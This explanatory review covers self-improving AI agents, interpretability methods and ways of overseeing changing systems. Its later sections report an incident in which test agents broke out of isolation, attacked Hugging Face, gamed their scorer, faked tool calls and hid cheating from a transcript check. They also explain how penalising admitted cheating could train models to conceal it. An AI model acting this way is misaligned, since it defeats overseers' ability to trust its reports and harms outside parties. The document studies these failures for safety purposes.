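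One of the tasks was to read an AI research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. After 100 rounds, the median score over five runs was 0.710 on papers outside the training set. A human-designed reviewing program scored 0.630.

The starting hyperagent had scored 0.0, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The evaluator marked all its answers wrong because they were in the wrong format, regardless of its judgments of the papers. The team acknowledges that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. One hyperagent's notes on its results imply that about half the papers in its training set had been accepted. If the same was true of the test papers, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The gain over guessing would then be about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 over the starting hyperagent.

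Some of the later edits were more substantial. Early versions only told the language model to be rigorous, while later ones took it through several stages with checklists and explicit decision rules, all of which a person can read.

The same runs also evolved the hyperagents on a robotics task. Each hyperagent had to write a *reward function*, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The score on that test rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The evolved hyperagents nearly always wrote formulas that trained the robot to jump, which works better than standing up straight.

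To see whether the editable editing part was responsible, the team compared several systems on the paper-review test:

| System | Median score |
|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents whose first editing part makes all the edits | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a diagnosing step that people adapted to the task | 0.590 |

The difference between 0.710 and 0.590 was not statistically significant, so the hyperagents may have been no better than a system that people had adapted by hand. However, the hyperagents did not need people to adapt them.

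### Moving the editing part to a new task

If a hyperagent has become better at improving programs, its editing part should also be useful on a new task. The team tested this by having hyperagents grade solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and froze their editing parts, so that they could change only the task part. Each then had 50 rounds to produce a good grader, and the team measured how much better the best grader was than the initial one.

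The team also moved the two parts separately. The last column gives the range within which the median probably lies, with 95% confidence.

| Part taken from an evolved hyperagent | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Editing part only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This well-designed ablation shows that the benefit did not come from carrying over a good paper reviewer, since the editing part alone did practically as well as the whole hyperagent. However, the graders all started at or near 0.0, and in the original task part at least, this was again because the answers were in the wrong format. Some of the gain may therefore come from the editing part having learned the real but modest skill of looking at the results, noticing that no answer counted and correcting the format.

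The head start also mattered less when the editing part could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from the evolved versions reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

To show what the editing part had learned, Zhang and colleagues point to two additions that hyperagents made to their own code. One records the score of each version and compares the average of the last five with the average of the five before. The other is a memory where the hyperagent keeps written notes for later rounds. In one note, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it should try to combine them. Two rounds later, it wrote that an edit had gone too far and that the reviewer was now accepting 94% of papers.

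These additions would plausibly help with almost any task, but the team's explanation is only qualitative, based on reading the code and the notes. An ablation like Thompson's could test it by deleting the memory from an evolved editing part, then the record of scores, and measuring how much of the 0.620 remains.

A hyperagent's edits are easier to follow than those of Eurisko or AlphaEvolve because its notes give reasons for them. But a written reason can be wrong, as Eurisko's rule about energy guns showed. If a hyperagent attributes a poor score to its last edit, it may be right, or the score may have fallen by chance, and later versions will build on the note either way.

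### Keeping up with the changes

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper warns that repeated self-editing could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". *Hyperagents* also warns that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 versions in two weeks, or about six a day, which is still few enough for one person to read every edit. Judging the edits is harder, especially in a hyperagent. The next test shows the effect of a change to the task part, but a change to the editing part may hardly affect the next score and still influence every later edit in that lineage. To approve such a change, a reviewer would have to predict how it will affect code that hasn't been written yet.

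In *Hyperagents*, a hyperagent could change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it called the language model, but not the evaluator, the tasks, the number of rounds or the language model itself. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed, except in one preliminary experiment. The researchers ran the hyperagents' code in isolated environments without general internet access, logged every edit and published the logs.

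These limits are sensible, but they leave two gaps. The team concedes that the hyperagents could still exploit flaws in the training tasks, even though they never saw the test tasks. The scores also did not measure whether an agent still behaved safely after editing its own code.

Later work has kept a similar boundary. Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system with three layers. The bottom layer plays text-based games, the middle layer rewrites the bottom one, and the top layer rewrites the middle one's strategy. The code that runs the top layer never changes, and all three layers use the same language model with fixed weights. The system improved its score by 39.3 percentage points on a set of simple instruction-following games but made no progress on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that a better scaffold can't make up for abilities the language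 model lacks, and that the search also needs informative scores to guide it. Zhou also cites a study in which evolved scaffolds fitted their training tasks too closely and sometimes did no better than using more computing on each task.

An evaluator that stays fixed can still be untrustworthy. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that tainted benchmarks can leave changes in self-modifying agents, and that these changes often persist after the agents evolve further on clean benchmarks.

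All these systems also leave the language model's weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than retraining, which alters a model's behaviour broadly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers hope that later versions will retrain their own models. An archive could store the resulting changes too, but only as differences between very long lists of numbers. People could see what version 114 had done because it had deleted particular lines of code, but if an agent learned to evade a check through retraining, there might be no code change to find.

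## What interpretability methods can show about a combined system

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do. Some researchers trace causes inside a network, some build a readable copy of it, and some train networks that are easier to read. Most experiments study one network at a time, but an agent combines a network with tools, a memory and a scaffold.

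### Changing an activation and watching the output

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. To do this, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called its *activations*. Probes, such as those used on AlphaZero, can't show whether a network uses the information they find. Researchers can test this with an *activation intervention*, in which they change some activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes, much as Thompson held cells of his circuit at a fixed value.

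It is hard to know which activations to change, because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. One likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has units. A *sparse dictionary* is a way around this. Researchers train it to describe the activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The d's are the patterns, called *features*, and the a's are their strengths. Training keeps almost all the a's at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

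In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their version of the dictionary, a *cross-layer transcoder*, replaces many of the model's own units, which produces a "replacement model" that approximates the original (explained in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*). For a given prompt, the team used the replacement model to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another between the prompt and the next token.

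Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. To check this in Claude itself, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

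The team got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in their paper come from these successes. They say that even in these cases they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method worked, an experienced researcher could often find the main steps in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

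The graphs have two known gaps. "Error nodes" mark the difference between the replacement model and the real one, and nobody can interpret them. The graphs also take the model's *attention* (how much it drew on each earlier token) as given, so they don't explain it. This second gap matters for an agent whose prompt contains files, notes and search results, since people may want to know why the model relied on one document and ignored another.

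A graph can also be wrong about the parts it covers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoder could represent a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right outputs but hid the actual steps. The usual penalty for using too many features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

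The Dallas graph contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas. The direct link may be a real shortcut in Claude or an artefact of the transcoder, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger because the team tested it by intervening in Claude.

### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers described a cheaper way to read activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the activations in the final layer, for the current token and later ones. For each layer, they averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

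J = average of (change in the final layer / change in this layer)

J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian, so the team named the method the *Jacobian lens*. The method multiplies a layer's activations by J, then converts the result to token scores in the usual way. This gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never does. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

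When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that each depended on an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

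The patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but this kind of reasoning depends heavily on them. In a further experiment on 90 prompts, the team split the model's representation of the intermediate fact into a part the lens could read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the team also prevented the remainder from influencing the readable part, swapping the remainder succeeded in only 6% of trials.

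But a word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases, so someone who only read the list could easily have concluded that it mattered to both tasks.

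The team suggests that routine tasks mostly bypass the patterns the lens can read. Misbehaviour that training had made habitual might bypass them too, which is one reason the team doesn't claim that monitoring with the lens is enough. Another reason is that the lens lists single tokens, so a plan whose main idea has no one-word name may not show up clearly.

### Copying a network into programs

An older approach imitates the network's behaviour with a readable model, without examining the network's activations. In 1995 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method for turning a trained network into a *decision tree*, a series of questions that leads to an answer. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule. The method trains the tree on the network's answers rather than the correct ones, because the goal is to copy the network, mistakes included.

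In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to POMO and LEHD, two networks that build routes one stop at a time. In one task, a salesman has to visit every city once and return to the start. In the other, a vehicle with limited capacity delivers goods and returns to a depot to reload.

Their copy consists of a set of short programs, each of which scores the possible next stops by a rule of its own. A small neural network, the *router*, decides how much weight each program gets at that moment:

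probability of a stop = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₘVₘ

Each V is the probability a program gives the stop, and each w is that program's weight. The weights add up to 1. If one program with a weight of 0.25 gives a stop a probability of 0.8, and another with a weight of 0.75 gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.275.

A language model writes the programs, as in AlphaEvolve, but the evaluator rewards agreement with the network instead of good routes. The language model receives cases where a heavily weighted program disagreed with the network and revises that program. When progress stalls, the system adds programs for decisions that every existing program gets wrong and removes redundant ones.

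The table shows how often, given the same partial route, the copy's first choice matched the network's. The last column shows how much worse the copy's complete routes were than the network's when each took its first choice at every step.

| Network and number of stops | Task | Evolved programs agree | Decision tree agrees | Extra cost of the programs' routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, 50 | Salesman | 94.8% | 85.6% | 3.02% |
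| POMO, 100 | Salesman | 94.1% | 84.7% | 3.79% |
| LEHD, 100 | Salesman | 94.7% | 85.4% | 2.57% |
| POMO, 50 | Delivery | 85.8% | 70.8% | 2.88% |
| POMO, 100 | Delivery | 86.5% | 69.2% | 3.94% |
| LEHD, 100 | Delivery | 85.1% | 66.9% | 3.53% |

The travelling-salesman figures are less impressive than they look, because going to the nearest unvisited city already accounted for about 83% of the decisions in the good tours that Duan and colleagues analysed. The remaining decisions are more interesting. In some of them, for example, a program favours an isolated city because going back for it later would add a long detour.

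To check whether such reasons were real, the team altered maps to make an isolated city less isolated. Compared with a control change, this reduced the copy's preference for the city in 71% of cases and the original LEHD network's preference in 76%. The stated reason seems to hold fairly often for the original network.

The copy is also easy to edit. On maps where all the cities lie in a thin diagonal band, its programs went from city to city along the band, which left a long trip back to the start. The team added programs that go out along one side of the band and return along the other. The copy's routes had been 24.2% longer than those of a strong conventional solver, and this change cut the gap to 7.0%. Adding the same rule to POMO's outputs only reduced its gap from 38.2% to 36.9%.

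The copy does well on the test of change, but editing it leaves the network unchanged, so anyone who wants the benefit has to use the copy in the network's place. Tests on larger maps also show why a good substitute can be a bad explanation. On travelling salesman problems with 500 cities, five times as many as POMO had been trained on, the copy's tours were 14.6% shorter than POMO's. Shorter tours are useful for planning routes, but anyone using the copy to predict POMO's behaviour on those maps would have been badly wrong.

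Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the method explains what the network does but not how. The router is also still a neural network, so people can see which program it favoured at each step but not why.

### Training with most of the weights at zero

In an ordinary network, nearly every unit affects nearly every unit in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI with far fewer connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

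They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do the task when they held every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task.

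The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A different circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far:

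signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

The model writes two closing brackets if a signal, the share of tokens that are opening brackets, is above a threshold. The researchers predicted from this that long lists would make the model fail. For example, with an invented threshold of 0.05, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give a signal of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. In 100 tokens they give a signal of 0.02, so it writes one instead of two. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

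This is an unusually clear success on the test of prediction, because reading the mechanism let people foresee a failure in new conditions. Pomerleau, by contrast, did not learn that his network depended on grass until the Humvee had swerved. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and examines single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

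Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

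Researchers have begun using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to write the other type. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that sparse models could be useful even if nobody deploys them.

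### One decision through a whole agent

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a laboratory. On Monday its language model calls a tool to check whether Supplier A has gloves. On Thursday the agent pays twice the usual price for gloves from Supplier B, and the laboratory manager wants to know why. The table shows what actually happened.

| Step | What happened | What someone needs in order to explain it |
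|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | The request to Supplier A timed out, and the tool returned "0" | The tool's code and error log |
| 2. Model, Monday | The model took "0" to mean "out of stock" and wrote a note | Monday's prompt and activations |
| 3. Memory | The memory shortened the note to "A has no gloves" and dropped the date | The memory's code and both versions of the note |
| 4. Scaffold | On Thursday the scaffold found the note and put it in the prompt | The search code and a record of what it retrieved |
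| 5. Model, Thursday | The model ordered from Supplier B | Thursday's prompt and activations |

An attribution graph for the token "B" might lead back through features for "out of stock" and "alternative supplier" to the words of the note. It would go no further, because the graph starts from the words in the prompt. It could not show that the note was three days old, that it had once been longer, or that it was false.

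To go back further, the manager would need the records from steps 3 and 4 and a second graph for Monday. That graph would end at the "0", and the manager would have to read the tool's code to find out where the "0" came from. If nobody had saved Monday's prompt, the manager couldn't draw the second graph. Many companies also rent their language model over the internet and can't see its activations, so they couldn't draw either graph.

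A trace can stop well before it reaches a tool. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back when its reasoning takes more steps than the layers allow. A graph for the last token of a 500-token answer takes the other 499 tokens as given. Explaining why the model wrote an important earlier token requires another graph.

Fitting a readable copy requires only a system's inputs and choices, so in principle researchers could fit one to the whole agent, and Duan and colleagues suggest trying their method on systems other than neural networks. But their networks chose among a limited number of stops, while an agent can write anything. A copy might also correctly predict that the agent buys from B whenever a note says A has run out, without revealing anything about the timeout. A sparse language model would make steps 2 and 5 easier to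 explain, but the manager would still have to investigate the tool, the memory and the scaffold.

Interventions also work outside the network. The manager could delete the note, rerun Thursday's task 20 times with a simulated shop to avoid real purchases, and count how often the agent still chose B. This would show whether the note caused the purchase, without examining the model's weights. It wouldn't show how the model used the note, but the manager may not need to know that. EvoReplay does much the same for evolutionary searches.

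### Five explanations that are each 90% reliable

Suppose that the manager has an explanation for each of the five steps and that each has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So there is a 41% chance that at least one explanation is wrong. To be 90% sure of the whole account, the manager would need each explanation to be about 98% reliable. These figures are invented, but a similar calculation applies to the copy of POMO, which matched 94.1% of the network's choices. If its disagreements with the network were independent, it would match 100 choices in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

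Real errors are probably not independent. If the manager uses the same dictionary for Monday's graph and Thursday's, a feature missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Someone who already suspects the model may also read every ambiguous record as evidence against it. Because such errors tend to occur together, the whole account is more likely to be right than it would be if they were independent. If all five explanations always failed together, the chance that the whole account is right would be 90%.

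But the explanations can also fail on different cases. One might fail mainly on old notes and another mainly on new ones, so that both are rarely wrong about the same decision. In the worst case, no two of the five ever fail together, so each is wrong about a different 10% of cases and the whole account is right only 50% of the time. If each step's explanation is right 90% of the time, the whole account can therefore be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. The manager can't narrow that range without checking complete accounts against cases where the true explanation is known.

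### When a partial explanation is enough

People often need to know only one thing about a system. The manager can stop the glove problem by finding the timeout, without knowing how the model represents gloves. Gao and colleagues similarly propose saving computing on large models by "seeking to understand less". Researchers could train a sparse counterpart to match a large model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

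A method that explains only part of a model can also show that the model deserves a closer look. Anthropic's team used the Jacobian lens on a model that had been trained to write malicious code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's responses, even for prompts where its behaviour looked unremarkable.

Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that a method detects it in 30% of those models and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing in a particular model, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

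(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

The check has lowered the risk only from 10% to about 7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think their own method could catch some problems, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that mattered. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

A partial explanation can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. For example, the one-step shortcuts in the toy network matched its behaviour, so they gave no sign that anything was missing.

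An accurate explanation can still mislead. In the laboratory example, a correct graph of Thursday's decision would show that the model chose Supplier B because of the note. The manager might reasonably respond by telling the model to trust its notes less. The agent would then start ignoring correct notes, and the tool would still return "0" whenever a request timed out.

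## How people can oversee a system that keeps changing

The laboratory manager in the glove example had to explain one purchase by an agent whose code stayed the same. An agent that edits its own code or memory may have changed by the time anyone explains its last mistake. The people responsible for it can search its records, read the reasoning it writes, retest it after every change, or try to prove that a change is harmless. All of these methods take skilled attention, and agents can produce work much faster than people can read it.

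### Finding the step that went wrong

*Failure attribution* means tracing a failure back to the mistake that caused it. This is especially laborious in a team of agents, where one may browse the web, another read files and a third assign the work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could take over the job. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams. Software had assembled all but one of these teams.

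They first had to define the mistake they were looking for. Let Z be 1 if the team of agents fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is *decisive* if

Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0

When a mistake is corrected, the later steps may change to fit. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and at first the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

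The researchers then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the same agent and step. It either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over the two kinds of team, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
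|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's main figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from two different methods, and the second figure is barely above chance. Reading the whole log at once helped the model compare the agents but made it harder to pick out a single step. On the longest logs, which had 93–130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive mistakes.

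A rough answer can still save a lot of work. On the hand-built team's logs, reading everything at once came within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time, and in those cases someone would have at most 11 steps to check. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An engineer could use them to decide which agent to repair first, but not to reliably determine why a particular task had failed.

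GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer methods have the same difficulty. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several and reports that all of them identify the step at fault much less accurately than the agent at fault. One reason, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), is that an agent may act many times in the same log, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

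Some failures may have more than one reasonable explanation, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 expert-labelled items that allows for this. In the glove example, the manager could have prevented the purchase by correcting the tool's "0", the model's reading of it, or the shortened note. The earliest mistake isn't necessarily the best one to fix, since a memory that drops dates will probably spoil other notes too. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by planting mistakes in known positions, though these may be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own. The tests in *BLADE* (2026) include both planted and natural mistakes.

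### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate what the agents had done and why.

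Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their two main sources. One was a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, which the agents had improvised although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

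The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. A flaw in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. They looked for ways to trick the program that would score them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked and secondarily to find answers. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they went to great lengths to evade this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

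No one could have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens and a person reads 20,000 an hour, reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for people to inspect. OpenAI provided the computing credits for this, worth about $400,000, for free.

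They checked parts of the reconstruction. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions, which they used to check their estimated times for the rest.

Other parts are less certain. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Like version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system under investigation could alter its own records, so those records are much weaker evidence.

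The AI analysts also made mistakes. One missed much of the data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts. The investigators had misunderstandings too, such as thinking until their third visit that "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project, when it was an agent's name. METR says it is less confident in its account of this incident than in its understanding of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

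OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had agreed to answer only seven questions, none about how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had also locked away the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not test their explanation by changing the model's instructions and running it again, as the laboratory manager could by deleting the note.

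One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, argued in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that nobody should call an investigation on these terms independent. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that the company also brought in other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its own key findings. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

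### Reading the chain of thought

Records of the agents' actions alone might not have shown why they attacked. An agent trying to steal answers could have taken many of the same steps as one trying to study the scorer. The investigators could tell these goals apart partly because they also had the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts.

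A model has to write out its longer reasoning, so a complicated plan is likely to leave some trace in words. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about creating a clean-looking transcript to fool the scorer. In METR's collection, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts, and looser definitions put the figure at around 50%. Agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it.

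The same agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents never learned to hide it from a scorer.

If that is the reason, a developer could easily spoil this source of evidence. Suppose that a model earns 1 point when the scorer accepts its work and loses 0.5 points if its reasoning mentions cheating. On a task it can't do honestly, it would score as follows:

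| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Admits that it failed | 0 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 |

Training would favour models that cheat without revealing it. A bigger penalty would not help, because it would never apply to a model that hides its cheating. A LessWrong commenter who makes this argument thinks developers could safely add a separate training phase that rewards only more readable reasoning. That would remove the conflict in the table, but the commenter is unsure about the details.

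The chain of thought can also be misleading without any such training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. Some passages are also hard to follow, and METR had to mark places where it was unsure what an agent had meant.

Even an honest chain of thought covers only one agent at one time. In a large group, each agent's reasoning might look harmless because no single agent describes the whole plan. When an agent edits itself, the reason for an edit is in the chain of thought of the version that made it. If version 40 misbehaves because of a tool that version 12 wrote, version 40's chain of thought may show only that it used the tool. Someone would have to go back through earlier versions to find out why the tool worked as it did.

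Someone also has to read the text in time. OpenAI's agents wrote about the attack in fairly plain English while it was happening, and OpenAI still didn't notice.

### Testing again after each change

A safe program can become unsafe without any change to its code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that decide whether to carry out a user's request. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, with results like this:

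1. The original program checks the user's permission before every protected action.
2. An edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the permission's version number changes. It passes all the tests and costs less to run.
3. The service introduces delegated permissions, which depend on a grant further up the chain. That grant can end without changing the version number.
4. The edited version goes on using the stored answer and acts without permission. The original still checks every time, so it remains correct.

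To test whether a self-improving system would recover, the team used selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine together with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. In 48 searches, the team introduced the new kind of permission and new tests after eight rounds of editing. Some searches then kept ranking their archived programs by the old scores, while others first retested those programs and updated the scores. The table shows how the selected programs stood after 60 edits. A fully correct program does all the work it has permission to do and nothing else.

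| Scores | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Updated | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe cases, the archive contained a correct program, but the system selected an unsafe one because of its old score. An archive of earlier versions is one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's strengths, but it did not help here until somebody retested the programs in it. After the update, the independent tests still found three unsafe programs by combining events in ways the search had not covered.

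The team also asked whether it was more important to retest the program about to run or the one the language model was about to edit. In a separate set of 72 histories, retesting only the program about to be edited left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same as no retesting. Retesting only the program about to run left none according to the original tests, but the independent tests detected two.

Failing a test must also have some consequence. Some systems keep the current version whenever all the proposed replacements fail, even if the current version has failed too. In one experiment, two language models each tried to repair the same 42 failed programs. All the proposed repairs failed in six cases with one model and in eight with the other. In each of these cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while restoring the original made it safe. Restoring the originals was bound to work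 because they were correct, but the experiment shows that it is not rare for every proposed repair to fail.

Going back to the original version also helped with repairs. Three other language models tried to repair the same kind of failed programs. After six rounds, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. The difference varied a good deal between models.

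Self-improvement still brought benefits when each new version was fully tested as a safeguard. The final programs were all correct and cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of the tests. Testing can cost more than it saves if the program is used only briefly.

The setup was least realistic in that the researchers gave every search suitable tests and a signal when the rules had changed. The maintainers of XCON at least knew when Digital had launched a new product, but the owner of an agent may not know that another company has changed the way its permissions work.

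The number of tests is a problem too. If an edit makes an agent misbehave in 1% of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

0.99ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1% of cases, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 300 tests, and repeating them for each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of self-modification would take about 24,000.

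### When the same agent learns different lessons

Two copies of a self-improving agent can also develop differently from the same starting point. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that save written lessons after each task and use them on later ones. They ran two such methods three times on each of 12 groups of web-browsing tasks. In 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, scores varied more between runs than they did for an agent without a memory, and in five they varied less. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation in any one combination, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without a memory and 7.8 with a method called ReasoningBank.

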